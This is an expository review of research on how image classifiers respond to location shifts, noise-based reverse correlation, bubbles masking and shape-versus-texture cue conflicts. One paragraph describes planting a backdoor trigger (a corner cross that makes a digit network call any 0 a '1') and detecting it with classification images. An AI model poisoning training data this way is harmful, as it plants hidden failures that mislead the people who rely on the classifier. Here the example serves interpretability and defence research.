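The model cannot produce the spatial property. Since a BagNet averages over locations, a patch should score about the same anywhere on a black image, and the next copy should have the same effect in every empty cell, apart from squares that straddle two copies. A network in which one cell activates and another inhibits must depart from the model. The simplest departure would be for a patch's contribution to vary with location while the contributions of separate copies still sum. The single-patch scores would then largely predict where further copies help, which Ouarti and Carmona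 deny. Anyone with access to class scores could settle this for a given patch by testing all 16 single placements and all 120 pairs, then checking whether each pair's effect is the sum of its two single effects.

Brendel and Bethge ran a similar check on ordinary photographs. They replaced regularly spaced squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the joint effect on the raw score with the sum of the separate effects. In a BagNet, the joint effect equals the sum if the squares are far enough apart. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction. The cells for the ImageNet networks in Ouarti and Carmona's study were 56 pixels wide. If these results carry over to black backgrounds, the effects of copies in separate cells should nearly add up in VGG-16, and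 less so in ResNet-152.

VGG-16 resembles a BagNet in other ways. Its raw scores correlate at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that roughly preserved their local features, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They inferred that standard networks also rely on many weak local cues. This plausibly explains the local and cumulative properties, at least for VGG-16, but it doesn't explain the effect of location.

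### Why a shift of one pixel can change the label

In theory, location should have little effect on a network such as ResNet-152. Its convolutional layers apply the same small filters everywhere, so when the picture moves, each layer's output should move with it. The network then averages the last convolutional layer's output over all locations, a step called global average pooling. An average does not depend on where the values are, so the class scores should stay the same.

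Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, traced the flaw in this argument to subsampling. To save computation, most networks keep only some of the values in a layer's output, such as every second one. For example, a unit might respond only when a cat's ear is exactly at the centre of its input region. If the network keeps only the values at even-numbered pixels, it keeps the response when the ear is at pixel 20 but discards it when the ear is at pixel 21. This changes the unit's average response over the picture, which may change the label.

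One test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each was shrunk until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed at a random position on a black 224-pixel image, and then moved by one pixel. No person would notice the difference, but the top label changed for 29% of the photographs with one version of ResNet-50 and 20% with another. For two versions of VGG-16, the figures were 11% and 18%. Trained copies of the same architecture can therefore differ quite a lot in how often a one-pixel shift changes their top label.

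Subsampling also affects the interpretation of Ouarti and Carmona's experiment. A network with subsampling can be fully invariant to a shift only if the shift is a multiple of its total subsampling factor. ResNets halve the width of their output five times, so their factor is 32. The patches for the ImageNet networks moved in steps of 56 pixels, and none of the possible horizontal or vertical distances (56, 112 and 168) is a multiple of 32. Every move therefore also changed how the patch lined up with the values that ResNet-152 keeps. An experimenter who knew the architecture could have moved the patch in steps of 32 pixels to hold this alignment constant and isolate the other effects of location. Someone restricted to inputs and outputs could discover the factor by trying many step sizes, but would have no particular reason to look for it.

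Blurring a layer's output before subsampling should help, and in a purely linear system it can solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss give a small example of why it may fail in a network. They blur a row of seven values, all 0 except for a single 1, and then keep every second value. The result is 0, 4, 4, 0 if the 1 was in the fourth place and 1, 6, 1, 0 if it was in the third. Both rows add up to 8, so their averages are the same despite the shift. But networks also contain steps that set low values to zero. If such a step removes everything below 5, the totals become 0 and 6. In networks with blurring, shifting a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed the label about 15% of the time.

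Training also matters, because networks are trained on randomly shifted crops of each photograph, which should make their labels insensitive to small shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that this works mainly for pictures that resemble the training photographs, where the object tends to be large and central. When the picture on the black background was about 220 pixels wide, a one-pixel change altered the label roughly 10% of the time. At 100 pixels, it did so about 30% of the time for the newer networks. Ouarti and Carmona's patches were only 56 pixels wide and showed part of an object, so one would expect their labels to be even less stable.

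The clearest evidence on the cause comes from changing the architecture. Azulay and Weiss trained two similar networks, one with subsampling and one without, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Both were about 80% accurate, but only the network without subsampling gave exactly the same answer wherever a picture appeared on a black background, even at sizes not used in training. Running a network without subsampling on larger pictures required too much computation.

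### How the border gives location away

The edges of the picture also cause location effects. A filter at the edge needs values from outside the picture, and most networks fill the gap with zeros (zero padding). *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed how this lets a network tell locations apart. A filter can respond a pixel or two to one side of the feature that triggers it. If the feature is near the edge on that side, the response falls outside the picture and the network discards it, but near the opposite edge the response stays inside. A network with one convolutional layer learned to distinguish patches at the top left from patches at the bottom right with perfect accuracy.

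In deeper networks, such effects reach further into the image. In another experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert placed photographs in one of two corners of a black square and added a black border. The photographs were 56 pixels wide, the same size as the ImageNet patches in Ouarti and Carmona's study. A ResNet-18 trained for the task could still tell which corner the photograph was in when the border was 128 pixels wide. No point in a standard 224-pixel input is that far from an edge, since even the centre is only 112 pixels away.

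A network that can learn to report location may not use it when naming objects. Experiments by Islam and colleagues give partial evidence on whether it does. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) kept the ImageNet weights of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 unchanged and trained a small add-on to reconstruct each point's horizontal location from the activations. On plain black images, the reconstruction correlated with the true locations at 0.75 for VGG-16, 0.99 for ResNet-152 and 0 for the add-on alone. Removing the padding from VGG-16 cut the correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38.

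Global average pooling does not necessarily erase information about location. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a network with such pooling learned to name the correct cell of a seven-by-seven grid every time. Averaging removes the layout within each channel (the output of one filter), but some channels can respond more to one part of the picture than another, so the pattern of averages across channels still indicates the location. Shuffling the channels reduced accuracy to 21.4%. ResNet-152 could be sensitive to location in the same way, although the network in the study was explicitly trained to identify location.

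Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network will use location when the task does not require it. The task was to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training pictures, one arrangement always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. With ordinary zero padding, a small network scored 99.8% on new pictures of the same kind, but 8.4% when the researchers swapped the two locations. It had learned the location rather than the order of the colours. With wider padding, which applies every part of the filter to every pixel, the network scored 89.7% on both sets.

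Padding can also make a detector miss an object. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied a traffic-light detector that found a clearly visible light in one frame of a road scene and missed it in the next. When they placed the light at different heights, its score dropped to 7% in one horizontal band. Replacing the zero padding with mirrored copies of the edge values removed this drop. They also found that ResNets with the usual 224-pixel input apply padding unevenly, with zeros effectively used only at the top and left. Retraining with 225-pixel input made the padding even and raised ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.37% to 77.67%.

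This matters for the choice of a black background. In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), networks learned to classify tiny pictures placed in the cells of a grid on black, white or average-coloured backgrounds. The colour made little difference with zero padding, but without it, accuracy on the largest grid was 78.8% on black, 48.7% on the average colour and 24.9% on white. A black background of zeros acts as extra zero padding. Ouarti and Carmona used only black, so their ratios might be different on grey or white. Many networks also subtract an average colour from each picture first, so black is no longer zero and the edge of the picture becomes a visible boundary.

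Padding probably accounts for only part of the sensitivity to shifts. Kayhan and van Gemert compared the labels of randomly shifted copies of the same photograph. With ordinary padding, ResNet-34 gave different labels to 12.4% of the pairs. Wider padding reduced this to 9.9%, and adding blur before subsampling reduced it to 8.5%.

Six of Ouarti and Carmona's eight networks have another source of location effects, because they end in dense layers instead of global average pooling. Dense layers have a separate weight for each location in the last convolutional output. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) replaced the dense block of a VGG-16 with global average pooling and a single dense layer. Over shifts of up to 50 pixels, this reduced the average loss of accuracy, compared with the centred picture,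 from 9 percentage points to 6. A version that pooled the output at several depths lost 5 points. A regular ripple in accuracy remained, and in a simpler test on handwritten digits, accuracy recovered whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size, as the subsampling account predicts.

Subsampling, padding and dense layers could each produce the spatial property, which could in turn produce the activating and inhibiting cells. Nobody has measured how much each of the three contributes to the ratios for the eight networks. Dense layers cannot be the main reason for the ranking, because ResNet-152 has the highest ratio but uses global average pooling, while VGG-F has the lowest ratio despite having dense layers.

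### Shifts in newer models

Later classifiers are more stable, at least in the labels they return. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera, so that one column of pixels leaves the picture on one side and a new one enters on the other. At least one of these one-pixel shifts changed the label for 13.6% of photographs with ResNet-50 and 6.5% with DINOv2, a 2023 model trained on a very large collection of pictures. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 30.2% and 15.8%.

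The internal representations were much less stable. Shifman and Weiss used them to find each photograph's closest match among 1,300 others of the same category. With DINOv2, at least one shift of a single pixel changed the match for about 38% of photographs. An experimenter who recorded only labels would miss most of this instability, but it matters to anyone who builds another program on the representations.

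Vision transformers, which split a picture into tiles and compare them, have the same weakness. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned a transformer so that subsampling and similar steps would no longer distort a shifted picture. In the larger of two models, a random shift left the label unchanged for 99.5% of pictures, up from 91.4%. Accuracy under the worst shift rose from 70.9% to 81.3%, while accuracy on unshifted pictures barely changed (82.0% to 81.8%). These shifts were cyclic, meaning that pixels leaving on one side re-enter on the other. Shifman and Weiss had found that an earlier network designed for cyclic shifts was less reliable under realistic ones, but Michaeli and Soudry's model also did better than similar models under realistic shifts. The redesigned model needs more computation than the original.

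Small shifts also affect models that answer questions about pictures. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels and asked the same question each time. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 6% of the shifts changed the answer, and 17% of the pictures had at least one shift that did. The figures were 8% and 19% for GPT-4o, and 7% and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these rates may not hold for the best current systems.

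Results for larger moves are mixed. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) describes a test that pasted 1,000 pictures into each cell of a three-by-three white grid. In five vision-language models, the output of the part that processes the picture matched the picture's caption about equally well in every cell. In *CIVET* (2025), by contrast, such models' accuracy on questions about a single object varied considerably across a nine-by-nine grid and was higher in the corners and the centre. The two studies used different tasks, and similarity to a caption is a coarse measure that could miss the loss of a detail such as colour. It is also possible that location matters only later, when the model turns the processed picture into an answer.

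## What can random noise and random windows reveal?

Ouarti and Carmona searched for the placements that changed the class score in the direction they wanted, and part of their result came from the search itself. Making the changes at random avoids this problem. In reverse correlation, the experimenter randomly alters a picture many times, records the answers, and works out which alterations went with which answer. The experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance which parts of the picture matter.

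### How noise becomes a classification image

The method began in hearing research in the early 1970s, but most of its later uses have been in vision, according to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*. Researchers still use it with listeners, and *FastACI*, by Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet (2025), is a software toolbox for such experiments.

Suppose an observer must say which of two pictures, X or Y, is on the screen. On every trial, the experimenter adds a fresh field of random noise, which makes some pixels brighter and others darker. The trials fall into four groups, according to the picture and the answer. The experimenter averages the noise within each group, leaving out the picture itself, and combines the four averages:

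C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY)

Here N_XY is the average noise on trials with picture X and answer "Y", and the other three terms follow the same pattern. C is the classification image. It is positive where extra brightness goes with the answer "X", negative where extra brightness goes with "Y", and close to zero where brightness makes no difference. Because each group contributes one average, a small group of errors counts as much as a large group of correct answers.

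The classification image has an exact meaning for a linear observer. Such an observer multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the products and some internal noise, and answers "X" if the total reaches a criterion. The set of weights is the observer's template, T. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, give the central result:

E[C] = kT

E[C] is the expected value of the classification image and k is a constant. Bright noise at a pixel with a large positive weight raises the total, so it appears more often on trials with the answer "X". Noise at a pixel with zero weight has no effect on the answer and averages out. With enough trials, the classification image gives the relative weight of every pixel, including pixels the observer would do better to ignore.

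In the purest version, people see only noise, but the experimenter tells them that half of the trials contain a hidden signal, as *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior* describes. This usually takes thousands of trials per person. Adding the noise to a blurred base picture reduces this to several hundred, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*.

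### Random windows, and a pixel they miss

In 2001, the psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced a variant called bubbles. It hides the picture except for a few randomly placed windows with soft edges, instead of adding noise. The experimenter adds up the windows from all trials with a correct answer and divides that sum, pixel by pixel, by the sum of the windows from all trials. The resulting bubbles image has high values at pixels where answers were more often correct when the pixel was visible.

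A classification image thus shows what moves the answer in either direction, and a bubbles image shows what helps the observer to be correct. Murray and Gold worked out how the two are related for a linear observer with no preference for either answer:

E[B] = u + v · b ∗ b ∗ [T × (X − Y)]

B is the bubbles image, u and v are constants, b is the shape of one window and ∗ stands for blurring. The important part is the term in square brackets, which multiplies the template, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two pictures. The blur occurs twice because a window mixes neighbouring pixels when it uncovers the picture and again when the experimenter adds up the windows.

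If the two pictures are identical at some pixel, the product there is zero, however heavily the observer weights that pixel. A four-pixel example shows this. Each window uncovers one pixel, so there is no blur, and each pixel has a 50% chance of being visible. Hidden pixels count as 0. The observer has no internal noise and answers "X" when the weighted total is at least 0.25.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
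|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Picture Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X − Y | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Template | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected classification image, divided by k | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Template × (X − Y) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected bubbles image | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The bottom row shows the share of correct answers when each pixel is visible. Overall, the observer is right 75% of the time, so 0.75 means that seeing the pixel makes no difference on average. Pixel 4 gets this value because the observer ignores it. Pixel 3 gets it because two opposite effects cancel. Seeing pixel 3 pushes the observer towards "X", which raises accuracy to 100% for picture X but lowers it to 50% for picture Y. The bubbles image therefore cannot distinguish a pixel that the observer misuses from one that the observer ignores, but the classification image can.

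Gosselin and Schyns replied in "No troubles with bubbles". They accepted the formula but argued that the template could still be recovered by using single-pixel windows and dividing the bubbles image by the difference between the pictures, according to Murray and Gold's *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004). In the example, subtracting the baseline of 0.75 and then dividing gives 0.125, −0.125 and 0 for pixels 1, 2 and 4, which is proportional to the template. Pixel 3 gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Where the two pictures differ only slightly, the division can be done but greatly magnifies sampling error.

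The missing pixels can matter because people often use uninformative pixels as well as informative ones. Murray and Gold list experiments in which people's answers depended on irrelevant landmarks, uncued locations and empty areas next to informative ones. A classifier may well use uninformative pixels too.

Gosselin and Schyns also objected that the linear model is too simple to set rules for research on recognition. This is a fair objection, and it applies even more to deep networks. But Murray and Gold had already noted that the bubbles image is harder to interpret without the linear model. A landmark that is the same in both pictures carries no information about the answer by itself, but it will still show up in the bubbles image if it helps a person judge the position of something else.

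### Do fragments change the observer's strategy?

Murray and Gold considered it a more serious problem that a person may use fragments of a picture differently when the rest is hidden.

They tested this with a Kanizsa square, which is four discs, each with a wedge cut out, placed so that people see the edges of a square between them. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and the observer has to say which. In a control version, all four discs faced the same way, so no square appeared. An earlier study by Gold and colleagues had measured classification images for both versions. People relied on one or two whole vertical sides of the square, including the empty space between the discs. In the control version, all three observers used a single disc, as did five more observers later.

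Murray and Gold repeated the task with bubbles on three students, who each did two or three sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials. About 30 windows were open on a typical trial. In the control version, every student's bubbles image had peaks at two or three discs instead of one, probably because they used whichever disc was visible. In the version with the square, one student used only a single disc. The empty space could not appear in any student's bubbles image, because uncovering a blank area neither helps nor hinders.

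According to Murray and Gold, the published reply did not discuss this experiment. It offered three other arguments:

- In a face task, bubbles and added noise gave roughly similar results. Murray and Gold objected to the way the classification image was calculated, and pointed out that one task without a change of strategy cannot cancel another task with one.
- People often see partly hidden objects in everyday life. Murray and Gold answered that one object usually hides a large continuous part of another, which is quite unlike looking through 25 small holes.
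- The contrast people needed to identify a face changed in a regular way with the number of windows, which suggests a constant strategy. But this experiment used 400 to 700 tiny windows, where earlier ones had used about 25 larger ones. With so many windows, some part of every large region is nearly always visible.

The Kanizsa experiment shows that bubbles can change an observer's strategy, but not how often they do. As a remedy, Murray and Gold also proposed multiplying each pixel by a random number close to 1 instead of hiding most of the picture. In their linear analysis, this yields the same information as bubbles, and the observer always sees the whole picture.

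More recent evidence is somewhat more favorable to bubbles. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, collected about 36,000 human trials on 40 pictures, using 50 random masks per picture and 20 windows per mask. They then made new pictures showing only the most useful regions, and tested whether people found the same pictures hard in both sets. At one mask setting, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.38 for pictures that showed the object without its background. Comparing difficulty picture by picture is a stricter test than comparing average accuracy, which Gosselin and Schyns had done with faces in 2001. The result is still far from showing that people use the same regions when the whole picture is visible.

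A similar problem arises in networks, even though their weights are fixed, because hiding part of a picture can change which evidence determines the answer. Many networks contain max pooling, a step that passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values. A simple dog detector might take the larger of two values, 3 from the left ear and 2 from the right, and answer "dog" if the result is at least 1.5. In the whole picture, only the left ear determines the result, and small changes to the right ear have no effect. In a bubbles experiment, some trials show only the right ear, and the detector still answers "dog". The bubbles image will therefore mark both ears. It correctly shows that either ear is sufficient for the answer "dog", but it does not show which ear determined the result for the whole picture.

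### Bubbles on a face network

Schyns later helped apply bubbles to a network. In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, Xu, Garrod and colleagues (2018) trained a ten-layer ResNet to recognise 2,000 artificial people. They used a 3D face model to produce 25 million pictures of these people, with controlled changes of age, expression, viewing angle and lighting. The network identified the right person in 99% of test pictures.

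The researchers split each frontal face into five bands of detail, from fine to coarse, and opened random windows separately in each band. They ran 12,000 trials at each of ten window densities, from 200 to 2,000 windows. For every pixel in every band, they calculated the mutual information between its visibility and whether the network was right, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other.

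The finest band showed no specific features. The map highlighted details of the eyebrows and nose in the second finest band, the centre of the face in the third, and nearly the whole face in the two coarsest. This part of the study used only whether the model's output label was correct. Other parts used the activations of every layer.

If the 120,000 trials were spread evenly, there were 60 per person. The maps therefore describe what helps this network with these 2,000 faces in general and reveal little about any one of them. They also treat each pixel separately, and another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that this leaves out something important. Accuracy dropped dramatically when only one band of detail remained. The network still scored 97% with only the finest band removed, but 16% with the two finest bands removed. It evidently depends on combinations of bands, which a separate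 map for each band cannot show.

Both kinds of noise also work on classifiers that don't take images. In *Probing machine-learning classifiers using noise, bubbles, and reverse correlation*, Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2021) tried them on a deep network that reads handwritten digits, a support vector machine that tells speech from music, and a random forest that identifies sleep stages from recordings of the nervous system. Support vector machines and random forests are older kinds of classifier that do not use layers of units. The method adds noise to training examples, or generates noisy inputs if the training set is unavailable, and needs only the classifier's decisions. They report that the features were easy to interpret for all three classifiers, and that the results for the deep network matched those of leading interpretation methods.

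Like Murray and Gold, they distinguish the parts of the input that carry most weight in the decision from the features most typical of each category. The two can differ, so a reader who sees only a coloured map needs to know which one it shows.

### Templates from a digit classifier

*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) reports the most extensive test of classification images on networks. Borji and Lin began with networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 7, and used about 10 million trials to compute the templates. The templates highlighted the areas where the two digits differ.

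They then fed a million 28-by-28-pixel images of pure noise to a small network that recognises all ten digits with 99.2% accuracy. For each digit, they averaged the noise images that the network gave that label. A person can easily recognise the digit in most of the averages, at least from 0 to 7. The network labelled most of the noise images "8". When the researchers fed it the ten averages, it labelled nine correctly but called the average for 8 a "2".

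These pictures can look more informative than they are. To test how much information they carry, Borji and Lin used them as a classifier. It multiplied each test digit by each of the ten averages, pixel by pixel, and chose the average with the largest total.

| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Average noise, deep network | 25.8% |
| Average noise, logistic regression | 47.6% |
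| Average of the training pictures for each digit | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's actual weights | 83.8% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the network's templates contain some information about the digits. But the network itself is right 99.2% of the time, so the templates lack most of what it uses to recognise digits.

The averages for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, did not look like digits. Borji and Lin took this contrast with the deep network as a hint that the network extracts features in the way human vision does. Yet the logistic regression averages worked better as templates. For a linear classifier, the method should recover something close to the weights, which need not look like digits. How natural a classification image looks is therefore a poor guide to how well it describes the classifier.

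The best evidence for the method comes from networks with a planted flaw. Borji and Lin put a small cross in the top left corner of half the training pictures of 0 and labelled them "1". The trained network classified normal digits almost perfectly but called any 0 with the cross a "1". Its classification images had a strong response in exactly that corner. The method also located planted marks in a second digit network and in one trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers knew in advance where the marks were, and the method found them from the networks' labels alone. These marks were also the easiest kind of cue to find, because each always had the same shape and position.

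Borji and Lin needed only labels to compute the templates, but elsewhere in the study they went beyond black-box probing by recording the activity of individual units and changing settings inside the network.

### What an average can hide

For a nonlinear classifier, the proof that a classification image recovers the template no longer applies, since there may be no single template to recover. The average still has a definite meaning. Suppose an experimenter adds Gaussian noise to a base picture and averages the noise fields, weighting each by the class score it produced. A standard theorem, Stein's lemma, says that the expected result is

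E[noise × class score] = (noise variance) × E[slope of the class score]

A noise map shows how steeply the class score rises as each pixel increases, averaged over all the noisy versions of the picture. In a linear system, these slopes form the same pattern for every picture, differing at most in scale, so the average recovers the template. In a deep network, the pattern can change from one noisy picture to the next, so the map will change with the base picture and the strength of the noise.

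Averaging can also erase a cue completely. For example, a classifier might output "X" when two particular pixels are both brighter or both darker than average, and "Y" otherwise. Among the "X" trials, each pixel is bright half the time and dark half the time, so its average is zero. The classification image is therefore blank, which wrongly suggests that the classifier ignored both pixels.

One can look for such cases by averaging the products of pairs of pixels. Borji and Lin mention such a method but leave it for later work. A 784-pixel digit image has 306,936 pairs, though, and a colour image of the usual ImageNet size has about 11 billion pairs of values. Cues that depend on three or more pixels would require averaging even more products.

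Differences in position cause a related problem. If a network can recognise a wheel anywhere in the picture, noise that resembles a wheel in any position will push it towards "car", and the average of those noise images will be blurred. This probably helps to explain why Borji and Lin's method produced recognisable digits, which are centred and similar in size, but not recognisable CIFAR-10 objects. They suggested much the same reason. The CIFAR-10 templates still classified 23.7% of test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

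A strong, repeatable peak in a classification image is good evidence that brightness at that place affects the answer for pictures like those in the experiment. A blank area is much weaker evidence that brightness there has no effect.

### The same noise for people and networks

A classification image is perhaps most useful for comparing two observers who have seen the same noise. Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for judgments of whether a face is male or female, in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*. They used VGG-Face, which had learned to identify individual people, and AlexNet, which had learned the ImageNet categories. They gave each network a new two-output final layer and trained only that layer, on 21,458 photographs of 52 people. On new faces, VGG-Face was 98.6% accurate and AlexNet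 89.3%.

The base picture was a blend of an average male and an average female face, which VGG-Face rated 54% likely to be female. The noise was made of wave patterns at five scales, controlled by 4,092 random numbers. Each network received 20,000 noisy faces, and 16 people judged 1,000 each. The experimenters subtracted the average noise in faces judged "male" from the average noise in faces judged "female".

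The map for VGG-Face correlated at 0.73 with the map for people. They agreed closely on coarse patterns (0.87 and 0.76 at the two coarsest scales) but only weakly on fine ones (0.25 or less). Sampling error may explain some of this decline. If fine detail has only a small effect on the answers, 16,000 human trials will give a poor estimate of that effect, and two poor estimates will not correlate well even if the true maps agree.

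AlexNet's map had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one. Song and colleagues concluded that a network must learn to identify individual faces before it uses the same information as people. VGG-16 was a good control for architecture because it has the same design as VGG-Face but had learned object categories. Its map was also quite unlike the human one.

It is less clear that AlexNet's map describes how AlexNet judges ordinary faces. The researchers multiplied 26,902 real faces by each map and measured the gap between the totals for men and women in standard deviations. The gap was 1.62 for the VGG-Face map and 1.58 for the human map. For AlexNet's map it was −0.35, which is in the wrong direction and barely larger in size than the 0.30 for a scrambled map. Yet AlexNet sorted nine out of ten faces correctly, so it must use some information in real faces that its map doesn't contain. This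 mismatch would arise if AlexNet used cues whose position or contrast varies from face to face, or if it responded differently to noisy pictures, which it had not seen in training.

The noise experiment used only the networks' outputs, but for AlexNet it needed scores as well as labels. AlexNet was biased towards "male" on the noisy faces, so Song and colleagues counted a face as male when its "male" score was above the average "male" score. For VGG-Face, this rule and the usual labels gave almost identical maps.

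### How many trials does a large picture need?

A simple calculation shows how the number of trials depends on the size of the picture. Take a linear observer who gives n pixels equal weight and has no internal noise. Code the two answers as +1 and −1, and measure the noise in standard deviations. The average product of one pixel's noise and the answer is then √(2/(πn)), while its sampling error after M trials is about 1/√M. To make the effect three times as large as the error, the experimenter needs

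M = 9πn/2 ≈ 14n

The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of pixels. A 784-pixel digit needs about 11,000 trials, which is consistent with Borji and Lin's maps beginning to resemble digits after about 10,000. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and needs about 2.1 million trials. Internal noise raises these figures, and a template concentrated in a few pixels lowers them.

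Murray and Gold suspected that the double blur also explains why the bubbles method seems to need fewer trials than added noise, since it leaves far fewer independent points to estimate. Blurred additive noise might need just as few trials.

A network can complete two million trials, far too many for a person. Borji and Lin ran a million noise images of 32 by 32 pixels through ResNet-152 in 2 minutes and 15 seconds. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, 2.1 million full-size pictures would take roughly four hours. The larger difficulty is that the answers hardly vary. Over those million images, ResNet-152 never assigned 564 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and GoogLeNet gave every image the same label. When used as a classifier, the ResNet-152 templates were right 0.18% of the time and those from a version of VGG-19 0.07%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

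Borji and Lin expected more samples to help, but for GoogLeNet, a million more images of the same type would probably just get the same label as the earlier ones. Class scores would be more useful, since they vary even when the label does not. Experimenters could also follow Song and colleagues and add the noise to a base picture near the boundary between two answers.

Researchers can also use fewer trials by making the noise less random. Borji and Lin built noise from the 250 patterns that best describe the training digits, which raised the templates' accuracy from 25.8% to 35.5%. About 100 images from a lightly trained digit generator were enough to produce recognisable maps. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (2024), the follow-up to Thoret and colleagues' work, also drew its noise from a reduced set of patterns and used 9,800 to 20,000 noisy inputs per classifier.

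If the noise already contains faint digits, any classifier that sorts them correctly will produce averages that look like digits, whatever features it uses. Part of that resemblance then comes from the noise. One could check for this by running the same noise through a second classifier known to work differently and comparing the averages.

Models that answer questions about pictures can also give the same answer whatever the picture shows, and that answer may depend on how the question is worded. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed several such models 400 patches of plain colour and asked for one of five categories, though they did not use reverse correlation. When the prompt described the categories as kinds of face, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B called every patch "human", while LLaVA-1.5-7B never did. When the prompt gave only the category names,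 Qwen2-VL never answered "human" and LLaVA did so for 12% of the patches. An experimenter who plans to use pure noise on such a model should first check how it answers when the image is blank, and repeat the check whenever the wording changes.

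## Does the classifier rely on shape, texture or fine detail?

A classification image shows where in a picture brightness matters, but not which cue the classifier uses there. A peak on a cat's flank could come from the outline of the body, the fur or the colour. To separate these cues, an experimenter can make them point to different classes, remove one of them, or mask one scale of detail with noise.

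### Setting shape against texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two with cue conflicts, images in which two kinds of evidence indicate different categories. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image showed a cat with an elephant's skin, and ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), gave it a class score of 0.64 for "Indian elephant".

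The source material was 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock. All four networks in the study recognised every source picture. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and left out of the analysis the 80 in which both cues came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The measure is

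shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and N_texture the number that match the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%. The same architecture prefers texture when trained on the original pictures, so the preference must depend heavily on the training pictures.

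### When most answers match neither cue

The formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, which can be numerous. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, ran a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs on the same images. On average, the top label out of all 1,000 matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. When the choice was limited to a preselected set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. The table applies these averages to 1,200 images.

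| | All 1,000 labels | Preselected categories |
|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the shape | 48 | 240 |
| Answers matching the texture | 252 | 360 |
| Answers matching neither | 900 | 600 |
| Shape bias | 48/300 = 16% | 240/600 = 40% |

With all the labels, the shape bias describes only a quarter of the answers. Restricting the labels more than doubles that share for the same networks and images. Kim and colleagues object to the restriction because a network whose first choice is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat", its second choice. But the people in the original experiment also had only 16 options, so comparing networks with them requires some restriction like this.

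A ratio also does not show how well a network uses either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network that matches the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that matches them 80% and 20% of the time. The ratio can also rise as a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with progressively fewer bits, shape bias rose but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. The networks also became worse at recognising both shapes and textures in a separate set of pictures that showed one cue at a time.

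Studies also differ in how they average. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but calculates it for each category and reports the median, so a category with few matching answers counts as much as any other.

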